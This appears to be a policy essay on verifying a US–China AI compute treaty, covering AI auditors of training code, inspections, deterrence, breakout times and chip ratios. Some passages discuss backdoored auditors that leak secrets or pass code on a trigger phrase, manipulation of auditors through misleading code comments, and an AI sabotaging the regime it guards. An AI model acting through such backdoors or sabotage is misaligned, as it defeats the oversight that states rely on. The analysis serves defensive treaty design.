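Economists call a version of the inspector's problem the buyer's inspection paradox. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to solve this in a simulated market, where AI agents bought passages from 725 research papers to answer clients' questions. An agent could read a passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the program deleted any passage it did not buy from the agent's memory.

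Agents gave better answers when they could inspect passages before buying them. What they had read was easy to delete, because running a model does not change its weights, and the text it is working on is held in temporary memory. But when Rahaman and colleagues tested whether the models would buy two rewordings of the same passage, or pay more for one of them without a reason, they found biases that led to irrational decisions. The models often chose better when they simulated a debate between one character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money.

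The models in that experiment are now old, so their particular mistakes are weak evidence of how a current auditor would perform. The market was also a simulation that its designers controlled, but a state would need evidence that its rival's auditor had not retained the information it inspected.

Shumailov and colleagues propose treating a model as a trusted third party. The participants agree in advance on the model, its instructions, what it may read, and what it may answer. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords without encryption. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only "yes" or "no", so the regulator learns whether there is a violation but nothing about how the software works.

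In an extreme version, they imagine a chip that can run only one model. Inspectors would compare X-ray images of the chip with its blueprint, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and erase its memory after each use. Existing chips are less suitable. H100s have no built-in way to guarantee that nothing remains in memory, so the operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off between audits. Shumailov and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because nobody can prove that a model will interpret a question correctly.

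In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) present what they describe as the first working version. They used confidential computing because the cryptographic alternative can take hundreds of seconds per token. They tested it on answering questions about a private document, finding what several private lists have in common, and searching a private database.

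They found that protecting the machine was not enough, because the model could still reveal secrets in its answers. So they trained the model to resist questions designed to extract secrets, and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. These measures reduced leakage to a negligible level and lowered the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points.

For database searches, their model reads every record for each question, so the machine's owner cannot tell which records were relevant. This would help inspectors, because a developer who could see which files interested them might work out what they suspected.

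The experiment is encouraging for privacy between ordinary organizations, but Duddu and He assume everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer and exclude attacks that measure a chip's timing or power use. Rival governments could not accept either assumption, so a treaty would need extra protection, such as the separate sets of computers in Cankaya's sealed room. A treaty auditor would at least return a one-word verdict instead of a written answer.

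### Reading one developer's training code

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP and counts reinforcement learning toward the cap. A developer declares a model with 200 billion weights, trained on 8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the cap.

The developer also declares an "evaluation" routine, in which the model attempts a large number of programming tasks. Testing a finished model does not count towards the cap. But a few lines of the routine save the attempts to a file, and another program later uses the file to adjust the model's weights. Generating the attempts, which total one trillion tokens, takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, and training on them takes 6. Together they add 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the true total to 1.12 × 10²⁵, so the developer has broken the treaty.

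Counting chip-hours might not expose a developer that declares all its work but misdescribes some of it, so someone has to read the code.

The two governments have already agreed on an auditor and its instructions. The auditor must look for any computation that contributes to the weights but is missing from the declared training total, and it can reply only "compliant" or "not compliant". The developer sends its code to the neutral data center, where computers compare the code with the commitments made during the run.

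A simple program then removes the programmers' comments and replaces the names of files and routines with neutral labels. Otherwise the developer could mislead the auditor with a reassuring name such as "evaluation", or with a comment that inspectors had already approved the routine. Language models can mistake text they are reading for instructions.

The auditor traces where each routine sends its results and finds the path from the saved attempts to the weights. If the code has 500,000 lines of ten tokens each, an auditor that uses 100 billion weights needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP to read it once. One H100 could do that in 42 minutes. The auditor returns "not compliant", and the staff clear the memory of the auditor's computers by switching them off.

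An honest developer might also save its model's attempts, perhaps for a research paper. If the auditor wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest programs, 1,000 audits of such programs a year would produce 20 false accusations. Most of these can be caught inside the sealed room. The auditor identifies the lines it flagged, and an ordinary program repeats that part of the run to check whether the saved attempts changed the weights. If they did not, the accusation is not released.

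No similar test exists for a mistaken finding of "compliant", because the auditor has not identified anything to repeat, so missed violations are the more serious weakness of this design. The states could estimate how often the auditor misses violations by planting some in test programs. By the sampling formula used for chips, an auditor that finds all of 300 randomly chosen test violations probably misses fewer than 1 percent of violations of that kind. This estimate may not apply to real cheating, because a state that cheats would try to invent a different kind of violation.

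Removing comments does not stop all manipulation either. A developer could hide a message in the training data or write code whose purpose is hard to follow. The treaty could require readable code and treat unexplained complexity as a reason to look closer, though genuine research code is often messy.

### Whose auditor to trust

The developer would have reason to fear an auditor built by its rival. A backdoor might make the auditor report "not compliant" whenever the code used a certain training method, so the rival would learn from the verdict that the developer uses that method. Repeating the flagged part of the run would stop most such messages, because it would expose a false accusation. The verifier would have reason to fear that an auditor built in the developer's country would report "compliant" whenever it encountered a secret phrase.

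Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for known backdoors. This is a large assumption for rival states, since nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out unknown backdoors. Scher and Thiergart add that an AI with its own aims might sabotage the regime it was supposed to protect if doing so served them.

Each state could therefore supply its own auditor. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* reports that in nuclear arms control, the United States and Russia each felt safe enough trusting its own chips. Separate auditors would also fit diplomatic practice. In a dataset of past agreements, Uppsala University (2026) found that states inspect each other directly under 95 percent of bilateral treaties. Multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time.

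In the example, both auditors would read the same code on separate computers. A "compliant" verdict from the developer's auditor would prove little, since the developer could have run that auditor beforehand and fixed whatever it flagged. The verifier's auditor would do most of the real checking. The developer's auditor would be more useful for contesting a mistaken accusation, by pointing to code that the verifier's auditor had misread.

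If the two auditors disagreed, the disputed part of the run could be repeated in the sealed room. Repeating it would not settle some disagreements, such as what a biology model was meant for, so a human assessor would have to decide those. The auditors could also agree and both be wrong, because two auditors trained on much of the same text may well miss the same things.

Separate auditors would also favor the state with better AI, which could expect its auditor to catch more violations than its rival's. The two states could reduce this imbalance by adding a frozen model that both had examined. Both would then have that auditor, though the state with weaker AI might still worry about its rival's separate auditor, which it could not match.

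### Who gets the exemption

Most of the work described here doesn't need an exemption from a training cap. The table uses the MIRI draft's limits, under which monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP.

| Verification work | FLOP | Treatment under the MIRI limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one developer's code once | 10¹⁸ | Not training |
| Reading 3,200 chatbot exchanges | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | Not training |
| Training the satellite-image model | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Allowed without monitoring |
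| Training an existing model of 100 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of audit examples | 6 × 10²¹ | Allowed without monitoring |
| Training a new model of one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Banned |

The first four rows suggest that ordinary auditing requires less than the circularity argument implies. Negotiators would need an exemption only if the regime required a new frontier model, most likely because cheaters had learned to fool the old auditors or because someone needed a model that was better at finding flaws. A treaty that restricted running powerful models would need a further exemption for the auditor, but negotiators could limit it to a few dozen chips in the neutral data center.

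An exemption for training would be far more valuable to its holder. The exempt program would keep a team of frontier researchers at work while the treaty held everyone else back. It would also produce a model that could find flaws in a rival's computers as well as in verification equipment. If the treaty collapsed, the state that controlled the program would start the new race ahead.

*Who Watches the Watchers?* argues that an agreement that exempts strong states encourages other states to acquire the capability it restricts. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, then built nuclear weapons and gained standing. India is only one case, and most countries joined the treaty and never built nuclear weapons. But an AI treaty would need the consent of China, which already has frontier developers and would have little reason to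 accept an exempt American program.

A joint program would be fairer, because both states could train the new auditor in the neutral data center and neither could remove its weights. But the staff would still learn how to build a frontier model and could take that knowledge home. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considers research unlikely to advance AI if it only helps to confirm what developers already claim about a system. Training a more capable auditor goes well beyond that, so the less experienced state would probably gain more from the collaboration. The leading state might refuse for that reason.

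Negotiators could postpone this dispute by starting with frozen auditors and no exemption for training. Each year, both states would plant new violations in test programs and measure what share the auditors found. If the share fell below an agreed level, the states would have to discuss a joint replacement, and they would rely more on human inspectors until they agreed on one. Nobody knows how long a frozen auditor would stay above that level.

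## Judging a suspected violation and responding in time

Sooner or later, a human or automated auditor will flag something that the operator cannot readily explain, and the two governments will have to decide whether it was a violation. If it was, the forbidden work may continue while they argue.

### From a failed check to a finding

Suppose the computers in the sealed room rerun an answer from a declared data center and get a different result. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip, the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case, or the operator may have run a different model from the one it declared. The failed check looks the same in all three cases, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

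A cheater has little to fear from failing a check if the operator can dismiss every failure as a malfunction. But Cankaya expects that treating every malfunction as a violation would lead to false accusations that quickly destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

The two sides can start by repeating the calculation on other machines, which reveals no new information. If the mismatch disappears, the fault was probably in the checking equipment. If it remains, its pattern may help identify the cause. A language model produces each word from the text before it, so after a single fault in the operator's chip, the two sides should usually be able to reproduce the rest of the answer by continuing from the wrong word. A software error should recur in other jobs that used the same version. If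 the operator ran a different model, the mismatches should continue throughout the answer. A careful cheater would try to imitate one of the innocent patterns, and could practice in secret on a copy of the equipment.

Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. They would also agree on a limit to the number of faults allowed in the verifier's equipment, because it could be designed to fail deliberately and leak one bit of secret information each time.

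A similar budget could apply to the operator's failed checks. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 3,000 checks a year, and an innocent failure rate of 0.1 percent, as in the earlier example, an honest operator would average three failures a year. If the parties agreed to investigate only after more than seven failures in a year, an honest operator would face an investigation about once in 80 years. A hidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would add about 24 failures and easily exceed the budget. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would add two or three, and would stay within the budget about four times in five. The number of failures negotiators allow would therefore affect how large a violation they risk missing.

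Once the failures exceed the budget, the verifier asks for an explanation. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the accused state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modeled the draft, allows ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the treaty's council can ask its technical body for more documents and hold closed sessions with experts. The operator might have to open every record from a suspicious week, instead of a random sample, in the neutral data center. An honest operator could reasonably resist this, since each disclosure puts more of its secrets at risk.

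Cankaya wants such a procedure to reliably determine whether a mismatch came from technical error or malice, but leaves its design to people with experience of nuclear, chemical and biological inspections. That may not be possible in every case. If nobody can explain a mismatch, the treaty could require ten times as many checks at that site for the next year. The extra checks would be a small burden on an honest operator and would make a second violation there much riskier.

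A state can also ask for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. This is the main way to settle a suspicion about an undeclared building. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. Meanwhile, the other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The accuser and the host must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

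In a day, a state could easily erase the memory of 10,000 chips, but it probably couldn't remove the chips from a watched building. Inspectors would therefore learn more about whether a secret cluster exists than about what it computed. Under the MIRI draft, finding the cluster would often be enough to establish a violation, because the draft prohibits unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. At a declared site, where the chips are legal, the committed records would be more useful than the visit.

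The draft requires the council's consensus for an inspection, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory, which is a serious weakness. A veto would look suspicious, but a government might also use one to protect a military site that has nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by giving both governments everything the technical body collects, so that each can reach its own verdict. Negotiators could also guarantee each side some visits that the other cannot veto, though they would have to agree on how many.

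### Three inspections or seven

American and Soviet negotiators argued for years over the number of inspections when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the usual American figure was 20 a year, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. That figure came from a plan to visit a fifth of the seismic events in the Soviet Union that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such events a year. The Kennedy administration later considered 8 to 10 visits enough to deter cheating. In February 1963 it lowered its figure to seven, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union would accept only two or three.

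Suppose that inspectors chose among 100 unidentified events at random and recognized every secret test they visited.

| Inspections a year | Chance of finding a single secret test | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Seismologists could better estimate how many events remained unidentified, but they could not say which of these chances was good enough. Anyone who thought one secret test would endanger the country should have rejected all three quotas, while someone who worried only about a long series might have accepted seven visits. In War on the Rocks, Daley describes both sides' figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

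Americans disagreed about how reliable verification had to be. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, would have settled for an "imperfect" system because it would still discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, accepted that inspections left some risk but thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty. McNamara's comparison seems right, because a government that rejects a treaty over imperfect verification still faces whatever its rival does without one.

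Khrushchev cared about the number for a different reason. According to Burr and Montford, he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position".

The two governments disagreed about how many inspections the United States had offered. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four, but the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten. Their conversations had been informal, with no interpreter present, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three. The negotiators then settled for the limited treaty, and underground testing became routine.

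The limit of 20 visits in the MIRI draft is a judgment of the same kind, and Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. In Daley's hypothetical agreement, the parties also decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. If they waited until the first accusation, each government would already know which definition and consequences suited it.

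### When the risk of getting caught deters

Cryptographers face a related problem when parties who distrust one another want to compute something together. They traditionally assumed either that everyone follows the instructions and only snoops, which is often too optimistic, or that a participant may do anything, which takes a lot of computation to guard against. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a model between these two, the covert adversary described earlier for the network-tap checks, and thought it described much behavior in business, politics and diplomacy.

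The *deterrence factor* is the minimum probability that honest participants will detect an attempt to cheat. In one method, a participant sends several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they are correct. With three copies, and a similar precaution for the inputs, the deterrence factor is one half. With ten, it is about nine tenths. Participants can increase deterrence by using more copies, but this takes more computation.

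Cankaya applies the model to treaties and summarizes the condition for deterrence this way:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If the gain is 10 and the cost is 20, a detection chance above 50 percent is enough to deter cheating. This version assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even if caught. Aumann and Lindell point out that robbing a bank is more attractive if a captured robber may keep the money. They also define a stronger form of security, in which a detected cheater gains nothing. With a gain G and a cost C, the required chance of detection is then only G/(G + C), the threshold given at the start for a violator caught before it benefits.

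| Gain, if the cost is 20 | Detection needed if the cheater keeps the gain | Detection needed if the cheater loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 50 | Impossible to deter | 71% |
| 1,000 | Impossible to deter | 98% |

Whether a violation of an AI treaty can be remedied depends largely on when inspectors discover it. If they discover a forbidden training run early, they can stop it before it produces much. Once the run has finished, the violator can keep a hidden copy of the model, even if it promises to delete every copy.

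The model fails most badly in the last row. If a hidden project could give a state a decisive military advantage, the gain would be enormous, and nobody could punish that state once the project succeeded. Verification would have to be almost certain to detect the project in time for a response. No one could plausibly demonstrate that a verification system was 98 percent reliable against a state that had spent years preparing to evade it.

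Plausible deniability also weakens deterrence, because a cheater loses little from a detection that persuades nobody. If inspectors notice 80 percent of violations but can prove only a quarter of those, a cheater faces a 20 percent chance of being proven guilty. A cheater may also doubt that the other state will impose a punishment that hurts them both. A company or military agency that decides to cheat could expect most of the benefit from a secret project while the whole country suffered the sanctions, so each government would need its own penalties for such organizations.

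### How long a hidden run takes

The time available for detection depends on the size of the hidden cluster and of the run. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, as assumed earlier, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
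| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

The MIRI draft's deadlines for judging a suspicion account for six days, five for the explanation and one for access to the site. On fairly optimistic assumptions, the technical recheck would take another two days, further disclosure and the council's decision four, and the inspection and finding four, for a total of 16 days from the first signal. To stop a 29-day run before it finished, the verifier would need that signal by the thirteenth day, even if the response then worked immediately. A three-day run would be over before the accused state's explanation was due.

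Suppose also that satellites, informants and intelligence together have a 10 percent chance each month of detecting a hidden cluster. If the search begins when training begins, the chance of detecting the cluster early enough to stop the run is about 4 percent for a 29-day run and 61 percent for a 290-day run. Even a 50 percent monthly chance of detection would raise the figure for the shorter run to only 26 percent.

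These figures leave out the months it takes to build a cluster, when it may be easiest to find. Finishing a training run also doesn't by itself give the developer a meaningful capability, since it still has to test the model and put it to use, and 10²⁶ FLOP would probably no longer be a record. But a violator could save time by starting from an existing model, and better algorithms would shorten training further. If computing requirements fell threefold a year, training that takes 290 days now would take 97 days with the methods available in a year and 32 days with those available in two.

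Resident inspectors could considerably shorten the time it takes to detect a violation at declared sites. AI Frontiers proposes placing them alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, where they could question employees and examine equipment. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to taking off from a runway without air traffic control noticing. This is plausible for a large run in a declared building, but resident inspectors cannot help at sites they do not know about.

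A state that no longer cared about detection could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips openly. With a million H100-equivalents, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. The other side would know from the first day but would have only about four weeks to respond.

Destroying existing chips and dismantling chip production would lengthen breakout far more than faster inspections could. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, unless better algorithms meant it needed less. They decided against this because it would also end the peaceful use of AI chips, and because they think inspectors can track the chips and verify their use. Judging by the table, that optimism looks risky if a state could hide 100,000 chips.

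### A low ceiling makes the same cluster worth more

The stricter a treaty's limit on training compute, the further ahead of honest developers a cheater can get with the same hidden chips. In a year, 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about an eighth of the limit for one model if the treaty allows training runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, 13 times the limit if it is 10²⁵, and 126 times the limit if it is 10²⁴, as in the MIRI draft.

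Supporters of a low ceiling can reply that slower legal progress leaves a cheater less to build on. A secret project benefits from published methods, better chips, and engineers who learned by working on legal frontier models. If restrictions on research slowed the fall in computing requirements from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a hidden cluster would be as useful after three years as one 3.4 times its size is today, instead of one 27 times its size. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient chips, partly because such chips use less electricity and would make a secret data center easier to hide.

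The reply is strong on how far a cheater could get in absolute terms, but weaker on how far ahead of everyone else the cheater could get. A government that mainly fears any country building an uncontrollable superintelligence should prefer the low ceiling, because it keeps everyone, including cheaters, further from that point. The factor of 126 is more of a worry for a government whose main fear is military inferiority. A hidden project could also do its own research, while experts in honest states would be forbidden to do the research needed to keep up.

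### What the other side can do

The possible responses differ most in whether they could stop a training run already under way. The entries below are rough judgments for a dispute between two major powers.

| Response | Effect on a run under way | Main escalation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the treaty | None, but frees the other side to resume development | A new race |
| Cutting off chips | Little for months, because the cluster already has its chips | Retaliation against other supplies |
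| Economic sanctions | Little for months or years | A wider trade conflict |
| Sabotage | Could delay or ruin the run within days, if prepared in advance | Counterattacks, including on legal data centers |
| Military attack | Could end the run within hours, if the site is known | War between nuclear powers |

Suspension is the easiest threat to carry out, since a state needs nobody's permission to stop complying. It helps only if that state can catch up before the violator benefits, and it gives up the restraint that both sides wanted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and racing. A milder treaty rule could let the injured state train one model as large as the violator's while the rest of the treaty stayed in force. But if the concern is that any model of that size would be dangerous, training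 a second one would add to the danger.

Chip cutoffs work better against a long project than a short one. They also deter less if they are already in place, as American restrictions on China are. In the MIRI draft, the council can require a violator to give up AI hardware, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States supporting a finding of violation against itself. The draft's other nonviolent measures include trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

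Only sabotage and force could plausibly stop a 29-day run after its discovery. Scher and colleagues would permit both as "Protective Actions" when a state has credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must try other measures first except in emergencies. It must also publish the action's purpose, targets and conditions for ending, though it may delay publication for security reasons. The other parties agree in advance not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

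That promise might hold if the United States and China acted together against a much weaker country, but it seems very unlikely to hold if one of them bombed the other's data center. Sabotage through computer networks is less openly provocative, but it also raises an attribution problem. Large training runs often break down without any sabotage, as Meta's Llama 3 run did, and a government that feared sabotage might blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

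Short breakout times make all of this more dangerous. If a suspected run could finish in three days and a fair investigation takes 16 days, a government that takes the threat seriously has a reason to act before it knows whether the alarm is false. Scher and colleagues hope states will wait for a ruling because the deadlines are tight, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

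At declared sites, a treaty could reduce the pressure by requiring the operator to switch off the disputed machines, with both sides watching, until the investigation ends. This would not work for a hidden cluster whose existence the host denies. A rival could also abuse the rule by using all 20 of a year's challenge inspections on the same site, which could keep it idle for 320 days if each investigation took 16 days. Requiring the accuser to switch off an equal number of its own chips for the same period would discourage this, but it would be a weaker deterrent for the state with more chips to spare.

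## Setting terms that do not favor one state

A rule that makes both sides switch off the same number of chips is harder on the side that has fewer. Most treaty terms favor one state in some way, even when the wording is identical for both. Even a duty to give notice of large training runs mostly helps the state that is behind, because that state learns when the next advance is coming, while the leader hears about models that are probably weaker than its own. Negotiators are unlikely to find a rule without such effects, but they can work out how large the effects are and offset some of them.

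### Three ways to divide the chips

On the ownership figures given earlier, American companies hold about 14.1 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies 1.12 million, a ratio of 12.6 to 1. Let U and C be these two stocks, L a common ceiling, and k the number of chips the United States may hold for each Chinese one. Three simple rules would then allow:

freeze: U and C

equal ceiling: L and L

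fixed ratio: (U + C) × k/(k + 1) and (U + C)/(k + 1)

The table applies them with a ceiling of 5 million and a ratio of 5:3. Both numbers are only examples.

| Rule | United States may hold | China may hold | American cut | Room for Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 14.1 million | 1.12 million | None | None |
| Equal ceiling of 5 million | 5 million | 5 million | 65% | 4.5-fold |
| Ratio of 5:3, same total | 9.5 million | 5.7 million | 33% | 5.1-fold |

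A freeze would only require American companies to stop adding chips, but it would preserve China's disadvantage for as long as the treaty lasted. The equal ceiling would idle 9.1 million American H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the idle hardware would be worth about $280 billion, though newer chips cost less for the same computing power. Private companies own most of it and would presumably want compensation.

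China's gains in the table are less certain than America's losses. Filling the 5 million ceiling would take more than seven years at the rate Huawei shipped chips in late 2025, but the world's chip suppliers together could fill it in under three months. An equal ceiling is worth much less to China if the United States keeps its export controls, so American negotiators could offer the ceiling and access to chips as separate concessions.

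The two sides would also have to agree on how much AI compute each has. Oxford Martin AIGI's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States at about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China at 15 percent, a ratio of only 5 to 1. On those shares, the same 5:3 rule would require the United States to give up a quarter of its chips instead of a third, and China could have only a little more than twice its current stock. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia from an American owner, an estimate could count the chip as American by ownership, Malaysian by location or Chinese by use.

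The choice of rule also affects how many chips a state would want to declare. Under a freeze, a larger opening stock means a larger permanent quota, so each government would rush orders through before the cutoff date and count every chip that might qualify. Under an equal ceiling, a state over the limit would want to undercount. Negotiators could prevent the rush by choosing a cutoff date in the past, but inspectors would then have to reconstruct old inventories from sales records.

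A ceiling on each training run, such as the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, would hold every country's new models to the same limit but leave the gap in total computing power. At 40 percent utilization, the American stock of chips could complete about 490 runs of that size a day and the Chinese stock 39. The United States would lose its advantage in the size of new models, but it could still run many more experiments and serve many more customers than China.

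### The naval ratio of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. The American delegation argued for basing the limits on existing strength, which favored countries that had already built large fleets. Today China could argue for basing limits on population instead, since it has four times as many people as the United States.

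Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. With Japan at 70 percent, the American fleet would be 43 percent stronger, too weak to attack by this rule, but with Japan at 60 percent it would be 67 percent stronger. Japan accepted the lower figure after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which would also make an attack harder. American codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's instructions, so the American delegation knew how far Japan would give way.

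An AI ratio would need a similar judgment about how much inferiority is safe, but with much less experience to base it on. Naval planners had fought wars with battleships, whereas nobody knows whether a state with 60 percent of its rival's compute would be secure, or whether a 5 percent shortfall might be fatal. The fortification clause may be the more useful precedent, because it shows that a state can accept a worse ratio in return for another kind of protection. A Chinese government might accept fewer chips in return for access to foreign models or a promise about how the United States will use its larger stock.

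The ratio did not end the competition, because the treaty left the number of cruisers unlimited and the navies built more of those. Developers under a chip quota would similarly work harder on algorithms. Many Japanese officers came to resent the ratio as a mark of inferior rank. In 1934 Japan asked instead for a common upper limit, like the equal ceiling in the table. When the other powers refused, Japan gave notice and left at the end of 1936. The treaty lasted 14 years in a period when new ships took years to build, but a ratio based on chip holdings in 2026 could look outdated much sooner.

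### Keeping the lead or giving it up

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for tighter export controls, which the company thinks could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies would skip safety precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. It argues that safety talks with China would go best when the American advantage is large. It also expects that advantage to compound, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and models, which help build their successors. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls would also help its business.

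IFP also wants a longer American lead. It would use the time and leverage from that lead to manage the automation of AI research, and would have the two governments write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability. One of its tests for a good policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious countries, and a treaty would also have to meet that standard.

A hurried developer plausibly takes more risks. The claim that an advantage compounds is harder to reconcile with hopes for a treaty, because a Chinese official who believed it would conclude that an agreement preserving today's chip gap would leave China further behind every year.

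Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has opposed measures that could keep it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that China has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". In the same article, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said China had already rejected a slowdown, and that with AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

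Better verification would answer the second half of Sacks's complaint, but not his fear of handing "the whole ball game to China", which is an objection to the terms. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among their treaty's drawbacks, though they think the lead is short in any case. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Their case for giving up the lead rests on the danger of superintelligence, so it will not persuade a government that sees the danger as remote or thinks six months could be decisive.

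### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, goes further and makes Chinese catch-up part of the design. The project's forecasters, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, call their scenario "Plan A" because it describes what they think governments should do, not what they expect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the bargain. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate existing ones. They then move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side can audit. From the early 2030s they gradually raise a single ceiling on AI capabilities that applies to both countries, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts.

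Developers would also have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that openness and a slower pace would let other companies and countries catch up. He wants this because he thinks a monopoly on advanced AI would be terrible whoever held it. The project thinks China would agree because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie. The main attraction for the United States is a lower risk that its own AI escapes control or that a few people use it to take over the country.

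In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman replies that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds or who gets the gains. The concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. He argues that one side might find the terms intolerable even if verification were perfect.

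Friedman also thinks Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. In the plan, the American government can suddenly direct private laboratories and data centers, although Congress, the courts and the states all have a say over them, and China accepts independent audits of activity linked to its armed forces. He adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under an international consortium.

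Plan A's creators do not treat it as likely. Friedman reports that individually they give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and Rodriguez and Cox give their range as 5 to 20 percent. This objection is a good one against treating Plan A as likely, but it is weaker against using Plan A as a goal. Friedman himself would keep an agreement like Plan A as a distant possible endpoint, and he favors notifications, inspections of declared civilian clusters and conditional relief from export controls.

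Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan does not explain how the two governments would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, so the US president calls Xi, and they bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The critic objects that states sign treaties partly to avoid settling disputes this way, and suspects that any procedure acceptable to one side would be unacceptable to the other. Neither power would like giving outsiders a tie-breaking vote.

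The same critic doubts that China will feel it needs a deal. The American lead in AI models may be eight months, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. One of Plan A's creators replied that if China catches up, it will have less reason to want a deal and America will have more, because the side that is falling behind usually wants a deal more. This seems right, so the same news could make one government more willing to sign and the other less.

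Limiting only the chips used to develop AI could narrow the gap between these positions. Kokotajlo suggests, as domestic policy, reserving 80 percent of compute for serving customers and 20 percent for research. Applied to both countries, this split would leave 2.8 million American H100-equivalents for research and 224,000 Chinese ones, so the ratio would not change. An equal research allowance of 500,000 chips for each country would change it, and the United States could still earn money from its other 13.6 million chips. IFP's similar idea of "pacing" would move resources from risky research into applications and safety work. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers on every large cluster, and reinforcement learning blurs that distinction.

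### If a small lead could become permanent

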